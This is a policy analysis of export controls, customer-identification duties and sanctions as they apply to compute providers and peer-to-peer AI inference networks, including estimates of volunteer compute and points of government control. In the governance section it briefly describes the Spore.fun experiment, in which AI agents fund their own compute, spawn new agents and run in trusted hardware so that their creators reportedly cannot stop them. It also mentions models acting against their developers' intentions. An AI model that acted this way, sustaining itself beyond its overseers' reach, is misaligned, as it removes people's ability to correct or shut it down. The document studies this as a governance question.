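The duties now in force come from export law, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. For years, export controls covered selling a chip but not renting it out. A client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent time in a third country on chips it could not buy without a license.

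BIS narrowed this gap in steps. In May 2025, it warned that a license might be needed if a chip supplier or cloud provider knew that a customer from an embargoed country was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover everyday inference.

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 as an example and lists customer checks and remote-access safeguards among the conditions. The BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also requires exporters to name any intended cloud users that are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or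 have owners there. These conditions bind only companies that apply for such a license.

Guidance from May 31, 2026 concerned who may receive chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, even if the chips go to its office elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace a buyer's ultimate owners, but says the guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

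The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes further. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or owner is in an embargoed country or Macau. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers' ownership. The rule took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the bureau collects comments and considers changes.

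It can also apply to chips already in place. Export law treats a change in how someone uses a chip abroad as a kind of transfer, so an operator who starts serving such a company on a large scale may need a license even though no hardware moves. Operators already doing so before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Reaching the threshold would take roughly 760 H100s, at a TPP of about 15,800 each, or around 1,800 RTX 5090s, at about 6,700 each. A chain of 93 RTX 5090s, enough for one copy of Kimi K3, reaches about 5% of the threshold.

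This rule covers inference, since BIS describes its purpose as controlling computing power for "training or running" advanced models. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. The duty applies to companies rather than private individuals, and only at a scale far beyond one person's use.

Under the November rule, a US cloud company can still generally rent a chip to a foreign customer without a license if the chip stays in the United States, because it is not exported. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that the government never enforced.

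### Bills still in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access by extending the 2018 export control law to cover it, according to the text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that BIS had no authority to require a license when foreign users trained models on US chips through the cloud. The House passed its version of the bill on January 12, 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the controls would be triggered by a finding that use of the item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

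"Use" is broad enough to include inference, but the bill would not itself require anyone to check a customer's identity. BIS would have to write rules first, and a narrow definition could limit those rules. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate version, S. 3519, defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the bill was still moving through Congress on July 30, and it does not appear to have become law since. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

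A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would be less demanding for providers. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two House members introduced it in June to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce.

### Europe, Britain and China

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a general duty like the one Commerce proposed. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop, supply or use AI systems and models, not companies that rent out the computers. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to protect their systems and report serious incidents. Its definition of a cloud service includes shared computing resources spread over several locations, which might cover a GPU marketplace, but the directive generally exempts small companies. British network security rules from 2018 also regulate cloud companies' security but don't require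 them to identify customers.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses to collect each business's name, contact details and payment account, unless the marketplace is small. A marketplace for GPU time could fall under this rule, but it would have to identify the businesses offering machines, not the customers renting them. Someone who occasionally rents out a spare GPU might not count as a business.

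China comes closest to a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for ordinary inference. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers of services that generate text, images or sound to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number. This requirement applies to jobs of any size, and most of the users are Chinese residents. A volunteer who hosts ten layers of a model for strangers would have no practical way to check their identities, and it is unclear whether the rules would treat that volunteer as a provider.

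| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must be identified | Trigger | Is ordinary inference covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US customer identification | Proposed in 2024, not finalized | Foreign customers | An account for rented computing | Yes, on rented machines |
| US training reports, same proposal | Proposed in 2024, not finalized | Foreign customers training large models | A large training run | No |
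| US license conditions for chips sold to China | In force since January 2026 | Cloud users in, or owned from, eight named places | A license application | Not exempt |
| US remote-access rule | In force since November 2026 | Companies based in, or owned from, embargoed countries or Macau | More than 12 million TPP from an overseas data center | Yes, above the threshold |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not enacted | Nobody until BIS writes rules | A finding of serious risk | Possibly |
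| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Nobody, since reports are voluntary | Suspected misuse | Possibly |
| EU and UK cloud security rules | In force | Not customers | Running a cloud service of sufficient size | No identity check |
| China's deep synthesis rules | In force since 2023 | Users of generative services | Using the service | Yes |

### Do peer networks escape these checks?

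An American who sends prompts to Kimi K3 through a commercial host faces none of the US identity checks in the table. The host may ask for a payment card or phone number, but mainly for its own business reasons. Someone who switches to Petals therefore avoids only the host's account rules.

If the Commerce Department completed its 2024 proposal, US companies would have to check the identity of foreign customers who rent GPUs. They probably would not have to check foreign customers who only send prompts to a model the company has already set up, because those customers don't choose the software. Foreign users could avoid the check by using Petals, but they could also avoid it by using many ordinary commercial services.

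The November rule creates a duty for anyone supplying a Chinese company with the equivalent of more than 760 H100s abroad. A company with that much work couldn't easily move it to volunteers. In the experiments described earlier, no split-model network spread over real distances generated more than 108 tokens per second in total. Whole-model networks and marketplaces can supply far more computing power, but most of them have a company that regulators could question.

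The claim is strongest in China, where the law requires an identity check even for a short conversation with a public chatbot. People can avoid that check by using an anonymous network, but they can also avoid it by running a small model at home.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

The proposals for cloud oversight involve more than checking a name. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that companies which provide computing power should act as intermediaries between AI companies and governments, much as airlines check passengers and banks watch for money laundering. They describe four roles:

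- A *securer* protects models, personal data and infrastructure from theft and attack.
- A *record keeper* stores basic information about customers and how much computing they use.
- A *verifier* checks who the customers are and, where possible, what kind of work they are doing.
- An *enforcer* limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Reporting to the government is separate from keeping records. A provider might keep records for years and hand them over only when the law requires it.

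Much of this relies on information providers already have. Billing records show who paid and for how long, and basic technical data can help distinguish training from inference and estimate how much computing a job used. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that providers can't currently verify finer details, such as the type of training data, without access to the customer's code and data. They also warn that the scheme needs broad international adoption, or AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight.

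The table shows how the four roles apply to the three kinds of network. Its entries for the split-model network describe a system like Petals, which has no coordinator.

| Role | Split-model network | Whole-model network with a coordinator | GPU rental marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Mostly lost: strangers' machines process the prompts | Survives in part: the company can require protected software | Survives in part: the company can set standards, but each owner controls a machine |
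| Record keeper | Only fragments: each node can log its own connections and traffic | Survives: the company has accounts, times and token counts | Survives: the company has accounts, payments and rental hours |
| Verifier | Lost for identity, but nodes know which model they run | Survives for identity and model, though prompts may be hidden | Survives for identity, but the company may have to infer the type of work |
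| Enforcer | Lost for the network: each owner can refuse only on one machine | Survives: the company can block an account | Survives: the company can end a rental |

Heim and colleagues want providers, as securers, to help prevent the theft of model weights, but anyone can already download the weights of open-weight models such as BLOOM or Kimi K3. For these models, the securer's remaining job is to keep the service running and protect users' prompts, which Darkbloom does better than Petals.

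A cloud company that rents out a server may know exactly who the customer is, but it has to infer what the server is doing. The owner of a Petals node knows which model and layers it runs, but not who is sending the requests. Darkbloom's coordinator is in the best position for verification because it knows both the account and the model.

Some marketplaces have no company between the customer and the host. Akash's lease records are public, so a regulator could perhaps read them more easily than it could obtain a cloud company's files, but they list wallet addresses instead of names. A hosting company on Akash can end its own leases, but the customer can then try another host.

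The scheme concentrates on customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. At Darkbloom's price of 75 cents per million output tokens, $10 million would buy about 13 trillion tokens. Generating them in a year would take about 2,400 Macs running day and night, each producing 175 tokens per second. Any coordinator would notice such a customer. Peer networks are best at hiding small users, whom the scheme was never meant to monitor.

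### Who would count as a provider?

The 2024 proposal defines an IaaS product as a service that supplies processing, storage or other basic computing resources and lets the customer run software that is "not predefined". GPU rental marketplaces come closest to this definition, and Salad and Vast.ai fit it. The definition includes free and trial services, so a company that charged nothing could still be covered.

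The proposal is less clear about who offers the service when a marketplace rents out someone else's machine. The marketplace is the natural candidate because it handles the account and payment. But the proposal applies to any "United States person" who offers such a product, and that term includes individuals, so the owner of a gaming PC in Ohio might count as a provider too. Both could check the same customer, or each could assume that the other had done it. Commerce has not settled the question, and it matters little while the proposal remains unfinished.

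A coordinator such as Eigen Labs probably falls outside the legal definition of a cloud provider because its customers cannot install their own programs on the Macs. Heim and colleagues similarly include services that give customers enough control over the hardware and exclude those that only provide access to a ready-made model. They note, however, that the four roles could still help if governments decided to regulate the excluded services. Darkbloom could therefore perform most of a provider's roles without legally being one.

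The owner of a Petals node resembles a cloud company even less. The node runs fixed layers of a fixed model, and the owner has no agreement with the user. A court could instead look at the network as a whole, since the nodes together supply a working model. The definition would still be a poor fit, because a client can't run any program it likes on the nodes.

The November export rule covers data centers and the people who supply their chips. An RTX 5090 is powerful enough to be a controlled item, but an RTX 3090 and Apple's current chips are not, so the rule does not cover Darkbloom's Macs. For other networks, much depends on whether a home can be a data center or part of one. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links.

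A marketplace with hundreds of hosting companies in Southeast Asia might meet that description. A few thousand gaming PCs in bedrooms share work in a similar way, but a bedroom would not normally be called a facility. Even if BIS counted the bedrooms as facilities, the machines serving Chinese-owned companies would have to exceed 12 million TPP, and someone would have to know about it. In export law, deliberately ignoring the evidence can count as knowing. The rule is less than three weeks old, and no court or regulator has publicly applied it to a peer-to-peer network.

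### Sanctions and token exchanges

Sanctions apply whether or not someone counts as a cloud provider. US law prohibits people and companies in the United States, and US citizens anywhere, from providing services, even free ones, to anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons. The Treasury can impose civil penalties even on someone who didn't know who the customer was. Broader embargoes cover most dealings with some countries, with exceptions for certain internet communications.

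A company such as Eigen Labs can check its account holders against the Treasury's sanctions list, but a Petals volunteer can't, because volunteers don't know who their clients are. The prohibition on serving blocked people still applies when the client is anonymous. If a blocked person used a volunteer's layers, the volunteer would arguably have provided a service, but no court or regulator has decided whether running part of a model for an anonymous client breaks the law.

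A 2024 US appeals court ruling about Tornado Cash, a service for disguising cryptocurrency payments, offers node owners little protection. The court held that the Treasury could not block the service's unchangeable programs as property, because nobody owned or controlled them. A Petals node, however, runs on a machine whose owner can switch it off. Having no company behind it may not protect a token network either. In 2023, in another case that didn't involve AI, a federal court in California entered a judgment against Ooki DAO, a trading project run by its token holders, after treating it as an association that regulators could sue.

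Cryptocurrency exchanges in the United States must run anti-money-laundering programs and, for transfers of $3,000 or more, keep and pass on identifying information. In 2020, the Treasury's financial crimes office proposed lowering that threshold to $250 for transfers across the US border and naming cryptocurrency explicitly in the rule. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the office announced in November 2026 that it had withdrawn the proposal, so the existing duties remain. EU rules are stricter and have required crypto companies to attach identifying details to transfers of any size since December 2024.

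These checks identify people when they buy or sell tokens for ordinary money. An exchange might therefore know the name of a Chutes operator who sells tokens, or of a renter who buys them to spend on Akash, but it wouldn't know what the renter ran. Petals and AI Horde need no payment, so people can use them without going through an exchange.

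## What policy analyses say can still be controlled

A government that can't identify a network's users might still be able to shut the network down. Policy researchers disagree about whether that would work when no company runs it. That depends partly on how much inference such a network could supply.

### The shutdown argument

Some AI safety researchers want governments to keep the option of stopping a powerful model, in case people misuse it or it acts against its developers' intentions. Open weights make this harder because nobody can recall them. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that releasing the weights doesn't give everyone large-scale use of the model's abilities. Serving many users takes specialized chips, which mostly sit in large datacenters and cost more than most people can pay. A government can find those datacenters and order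 their operators to stop.

A true peer-to-peer network, whose participants would start and coordinate all the work themselves, could remove that option. Kryś and colleagues argue that such a network might run inference with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Petals comes close to this description, but Darkbloom doesn't fit it because Eigen Labs runs its coordinator. Kryś and colleagues write mainly about training, and they note that no training project had yet become fully decentralized.

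Kryś and colleagues also argue that computing power still matters, because spreading the work over many places doesn't reduce the computing it takes, and the big cloud companies can copy any technique that volunteers invent. They therefore expect those companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

How compatible these two claims are depends on how much computing power volunteers could supply. By closing datacenters, a government could stop nearly all use of a model if volunteers could supply only a little, but much of that use would continue if they could match a large cloud company. Kryś and colleagues call for an estimate of how much computing power consumer GPUs could provide together, but they don't make one.

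### How much volunteers could supply

Their example of what volunteers can assemble is Folding@home, which had 280,000 GPUs at its peak. They warn against converting its raw computing power directly into AI work. As *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* explains, Folding@home's simulations ran independently of one another, unlike the stages of a split model. The estimate below therefore takes only the number of cards from Folding@home and makes these assumptions about the rest:

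- All 280,000 cards are online all the time. Each has 24 GB of memory and reads 1 TB per second.
- The model has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits. It uses 40 billion of them for each token, as GLM-5.2 does.
- Each card holds 20 GB of weights and keeps 4 GB for KV caches. One copy of the model then needs a chain of 25 cards, and the network has 11,200 chains.
- Each hop takes 50 ms, and a token needs 26 hops. Every owner can upload at 100 Mbit/s, and one token's activations take 14 KB.
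- No node fails, and nobody uses speculative decoding.

The low figure assumes no pipelining, so each chain works on one request and finishes a token before starting the next. The hops take 1.3 seconds per token, and reading the active weights and sending the data add about 0.05 seconds, so each chain produces 0.74 tokens per second and the whole network produces about 8,300.

For the high figure, each card processes a group of eight requests, passes it on and immediately starts another. Reading its 20 GB of weights takes 20 ms, so a chain completes 50 groups, or 400 tokens, per second. Sending a group takes about 9 ms, so the connections can keep up. The network produces about 4.5 million tokens per second.

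| | Without pipelining | With pipelining |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in each chain at once | 1 | About 800 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Tokens per minute, whole network | 500,000 | 270 million |
| Tokens per month, whole network | 21 billion | 11.6 trillion |
| Compared with Google's API traffic | 0.0016% | 0.8% |

The last row uses a figure from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, reportedly handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. All of Google's AI products together handled over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The high figure is about 0.4% of that total.

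Google's totals are an imperfect basis for comparison. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that an earlier total measured computing effort more than real use. The totals probably also include prompts, while the estimate counts only generated tokens. Volunteers would have to send prompts through the same connections. At 100 Mbit/s, a connection can carry the activations of about 870 tokens per second, whether they come from a prompt or an answer. That limits the network to about 590 million tokens a minute in total, or 1.8% of Google's API traffic. With home uploads of 20 Mbit/s, the limit falls to under 0.4%.

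Most of the assumptions favour the network. Few gaming cards had 24 GB of memory when Folding@home peaked in 2020, and owners switch their computers off. The high figure also depends on a very compact KV cache. At 33 KiB per token, the smallest size mentioned earlier, each of the 800 requests has room for about 3,600 tokens. On the other hand, speculative decoding could make each answer much faster, and the network could have more than 280,000 cards. Pearl's miners supplied the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s within weeks. But even ten times as many cards would generate only about 8% as many tokens as Google's API handles.

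The same cards could generate many more tokens without splitting a model. If each one ran its own 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, it would generate about 70 tokens per second for a single user. Together they would generate 1.2 billion tokens a minute, more than four times the high figure. So volunteers' cards have the most capacity for small models, which their owners can already run without a network.

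Closing the large datacenters would therefore stop nearly all use of a trillion-parameter model. If a datacenter GPU generated 1,000 tokens per second with the model, about 4,500 such GPUs would match the entire volunteer network at its best. The closures wouldn't stop every copy, and a single chain at the low figure would still produce about 64,000 tokens a day, which could be enough for one person to do harm. But no government can be sure of stopping every copy once the weights are public, because anyone who can afford a machine with enough memory can run the model privately.

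### Nobody to address, or nobody who can stop it

Shutting down a system usually means ordering someone to do it. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. In an *accountability gap*, nobody can find a person or company to hold responsible. In an *incapacitation gap*, the authorities know who is responsible, but that person or company can't stop the system.

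Petals users have no accounts, so there may be nobody to hold responsible for a harmful request. Its developers are named on their papers, but they can't switch off other people's machines, and each node's owner can switch off only that node. Darkbloom largely avoids both problems because Eigen Labs has customer accounts and a coordinator it can turn off.

Hu and Rong argue that rules can fail even when a system is only partly decentralized. Someone can combine a model that nobody can recall with computers rented from a permissionless marketplace and a crypto wallet that no bank controls. Their most extreme example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents. The agents run inside trusted execution environments, so the people who started them can't look inside or take their money and, according to Hu and Rong, can't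 stop them.

That example overstates the incapacitation gap, because the agents still run on physical machines, which their owners can unplug. The agents could perhaps pay someone else to host them, but they couldn't run if every host refused. Hu and Rong's main example provides some evidence on whether enough owners would refuse.

### What the sanctions did to Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain and several others. Users deposit equal amounts of cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw them to new addresses, which hides who paid whom. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned it, alleging that criminals had used it to launder money. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of its founders, to more than five years in prison. The programs kept running because nobody can change or delete them. Hu and Rong conclude that the punishment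 had no effect on the running code.

The sanctions greatly reduced the number of people using the code. In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) counted deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains. Before the sanctions, Ethereum alone averaged more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week. Within a month, activity on all three had fallen by more than 90%. The number of new users fell just as sharply, and the pools for the largest deposits emptied first.

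In 2024, an appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't block the unchangeable programs. The court rejected a comparison with vending machines because a vending machine has an owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to the department's *Notice* (2025) to a federal court in Texas. It left one of the founders, Roman Semenov, on the list, according to *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a statement from the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that welcomed the decision. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

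Users didn't come back in large numbers after the delisting. Cristodaro and colleagues found no clear rise in transactions through June 2025, although their abstract mentions a partial recovery. Their data cover only three months after the delisting, and people may have stayed away because prosecutors were still pursuing the founders.

*Regulating decentralized systems* (2024), by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, also reports a lasting fall in transactions and in the variety of users. But net flows, meaning deposits minus withdrawals, recovered to or above their earlier level in most pools. This can happen even when far fewer people use a service, because a week with 100 deposits and 80 withdrawals has the same net flow as one with 1,000 deposits and 980 withdrawals. It doesn't explain why Cristodaro and colleagues found money steadily leaving the pools, so the two studies agree that use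 fell but still disagree about the money.

Cristodaro and colleagues counted only the official programs, not copies, so some users may have moved to another service instead of giving up. The data show that sanctions can empty one decentralized service, but not that they reduced money laundering overall.

### Would an inference network empty in the same way?

The cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash hides each user among all the others, so every departure makes it less useful to those who stay. Cristodaro and colleagues compare the result to a bank run. Petals doesn't have this weakness, because when a user leaves, everyone else gets answers faster.

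But a split-model network fails if it has too few nodes to hold the whole model. Suppose a network has 250 nodes and a model needs 25, so the network can hold ten copies. If 90% of the owners left, as Tornado Cash's users did, the remaining nodes could hold exactly one copy. If one more left, the network couldn't run the model. A network where each node holds the whole model would also lose 90% of its capacity, but each remaining node could still answer requests.

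Some owners would probably stay on principle. In Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), Jon Durfee and Michael Lee of the New York Fed examine how Ethereum's block proposers, who choose which transactions to add to the blockchain, responded to the sanctions on Tornado Cash. The two largest proposers, with about 40% of blocks between them, kept accepting blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions, even though those blocks paid 15% to 23% less in fees. Durfee and Lee conclude that large participants who value resistance to censorship make the system more resistant.

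A few large participants have a lot of influence over what a decentralized network allows. If two companies owned 40% of an inference network's GPUs, a regulator could start with them. However, some of Ethereum's proposers did not have to obey US sanctions, and some GPU owners in other countries would not have to either.

### Rules built into protocols

Hu and Rong propose building restrictions into the protocol, the shared technical rules that let a network's computers work together. The protocol could block a forbidden action even if the user had never heard of the restriction, so nobody would need to find and punish the person responsible.

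Policy analyses discuss two draft standards for AI agents on Ethereum. ERC-8004 creates public registries that record agents' identities, reputations and checked work. An agent that isn't registered can't build up a reputation or be found through them. ERC-8183 holds back payment for a job until an evaluator approves the result. An optional addition can block the job at the start if the agent's reputation is too low.

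A paid inference network could use both standards. Its nodes could accept requests only from registered clients, and the protocol could withhold payment unless a safety filter had checked the request. Hu and Rong point out that neither standard depends on identifying a person, which helps in governing autonomous agents but makes the standards a poor substitute for customer checks. A client with a bad record could register again under another name unless registration required a deposit.

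Free networks such as Petals don't pay their nodes, so withholding payment can't be used to enforce a rule. The nodes run open-source software that each owner can change, so a rule written into the software binds only the owners who leave it in. A request that breaks the rule could still run if every layer of the model had at least one node that ignored the rule.

Hu and Rong acknowledge that both standards are drafts that few people use, and that they govern only agents that choose to take part. Agents can also move to a blockchain with looser rules. Hu and Rong think that last problem is easier than finding anonymous users, because relatively few people design blockchains, maintain the main software or make trusted hardware, and governments can usually identify them.

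That would give a great deal of power to a protocol's designers, who are not elected like the legislatures that authorize building codes. Hu and Rong therefore want such rules to have a legitimate source of authority, a plain explanation for outsiders, a way for people to challenge and change them, and safeguards against control by a small group. Voting by token holders doesn't meet these conditions well, since it gives the richest holders the most votes. A rule that nobody can change is also a problem if it turns out to be bad.

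### The case for networks nobody controls

The main attraction of these networks is also that they are hard to stop. If a few companies run all the capable models, they decide who can use them, at what price and for what purposes, and a government can pressure all of them at once. Kryś and colleagues cite researchers who argue that widespread access to AI could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. Models that many people own together might provide that access cheaply.

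Censorship is the clearest case. In China, public chatbots have to verify users' identities, so anyone who asks about a banned subject leaves a record under their own name. A network without accounts keeps no such record, although the owner of a node may see the question. Hu and Rong also see some value in systems that an authoritarian government can't easily change.

How much a peer-to-peer network adds to this depends on what else people can use. A small model on a home computer protects better against censorship, because no stranger handles the prompt and no other machine has to be online. The network matters most to people who can't afford that computer or who need a larger model. By the estimate above, they would wait 11 to 17 minutes for a 500-token reply.

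Peer-to-peer networks also leave some power concentrated. They can run only models whose developers release the weights, and few organizations can afford to train a large model. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to matter more if those developers stop releasing weights. Ownership can also become concentrated again, as it did among Ethereum's block proposers.

### Why misuse might go elsewhere

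Even if nobody could stop such a network, a sceptic could doubt that it would make much difference, because someone planning serious harm has easier options. Most US cloud customers face no legal identity check, and a model as capable as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would fit on four good gaming cards. A volunteer network is slow by comparison and may stop in the middle of an answer, and the strangers running its nodes can reconstruct much of a criminal's prompt.

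Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could do without it. They think governments may not need to act if decentralized AI stays well behind the leading models and defences improve in time. By that standard, today's split-model networks add little risk. They may add some when a person has no suitable hardware and wants to avoid a commercial account, but a network's published figures don't show how many of its users fit this description or what they use it for.

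The sceptical argument depends on the alternatives staying available and the networks staying slow. If every cloud company had to identify its customers, anonymous networks would become more attractive to criminals and to many people who value their privacy. Shard generated 30 tokens per second across six states, which is fast enough for conversation, although the test had only one user and ran on machines that one developer had set up.

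Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter essay, goes further and warns that attempts to control AI could drive much of its development "into the dark", as happened in the war on drugs. The essay is about training and criticizes customer checks that apply only above a certain amount of computing power. Developers keep getting more out of the same chips, so a threshold set for today's most capable models soon misses equally capable ones. The essay considers a volunteer project like Folding@home unlikely for AI training. It predicted that the US proposal for customer checks would almost certainly become policy. More than two years later, the Commerce Department hasn't finalized the proposal, so nobody has been able to observe whether such checks push customers towards peer-to-peer networks.

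### The remaining points of control

Even a network that no company runs depends on services that others provide. The table lists where a government could still act, which networks each action would affect most, and how it would burden lawful users.

| Point of control | Most effective against | Least effective against | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | Whole-model networks and rental marketplaces run by a company | Petals and private groups | Less privacy, and no anonymous use if everyone must be identified |
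| Software repositories | New or fast-changing networks of any kind | Nodes that already have the software | Researchers and unrelated projects lose shared code |
| Model hosts | Split-model networks, whose nodes often change layers | Whole-model nodes that already have the files | Everyone else who uses the model loses easy access |
| Token exchanges | Networks that pay in tokens | Free networks, and Darkbloom, which pays in dollars | More identity checks for all token holders, and losses if an exchange drops a token |
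| App stores and device makers | Phone apps, and networks that rely on trusted hardware | Ordinary programs on PCs | Device makers gain more say over what owners can run |
| Chip sales | Large new datacenters | Gaming cards that people already own | Higher costs or no access for buyers in restricted countries |

*Coordinators* offer the quickest and most precise control. Eigen Labs can close one Darkbloom account without affecting anyone else, or turn off the whole service. Checking every user's identity would cost more. A paid service can spread that cost over its customers, but AI Horde is free and allows anonymous use, so it might have to close if such checks were required. Petals has no coordinator, and turning off its bootstrap servers would only make it harder for new nodes to join.

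*Software repositories* can hinder a network's future development by removing its code, but they have less influence over copies already running. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, removed Tornado Cash's code in August 2022 and restored it the next month. The programs on the blockchain kept running. A removal would disrupt an inference network more because its software needs frequent updates to support new models. Removing shared components would also affect other projects. Many programs unrelated to AI use libp2p, Petals' connection software. The maintainers of a network's main software could act more narrowly by adding a safety rule to an update, which would reach every GPU owner who installed it.

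*Model hosts* matter more to Petals than to Darkbloom. A Petals node that moves to a new part of the model has to download different layers, usually from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed the model, gaps in the network would gradually become harder to fill. A node that runs the whole model downloads the files once and can keep using them. But removal would also affect every university, company and hobbyist that wanted the model. Meta's requirement that people request access before downloading Llama 2 is a milder control, since lawful users give up some time and privacy but can still get the model.

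*Token exchanges* can affect a network's supply of GPUs. Pearl's miners earned almost all their money from people who bought the coin, and an owner who can't sell tokens has little reason to keep a machine running. If the major exchanges stopped trading a network's token, many of its nodes would probably leave within weeks. Ordinary holders would also lose money, even those who had never used the network. Stripe has a similar role for Darkbloom because it pays the Macs' owners.

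*App stores* have little control over networks of gaming PCs, because people can install PC programs from anywhere. Apple has more control through its hardware. Darkbloom's privacy protections rely on certificates from Apple, so Apple could end those protections for every Mac on the network. Hu and Rong count the makers of trusted hardware among the new centres of power for this reason. But lawful businesses also use this kind of hardware to protect their data, and a company that can refuse certificates to an unpopular program could do the same to other programs.

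Controls on *chip sales* would affect every kind of network, but slowly. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on memory speed and on the equipment that connects chips inside a server. They are writing about training, but memory speed also limits how fast a GPU generates tokens. Such controls would mainly slow the growth of large datacenters abroad. People would still have the gaming cards they already own, which can work for years. Extending the controls to new gaming cards would make it harder to build a large volunteer network in the restricted countries, but it would also make the cards harder to get for gamers, film editors and students there.
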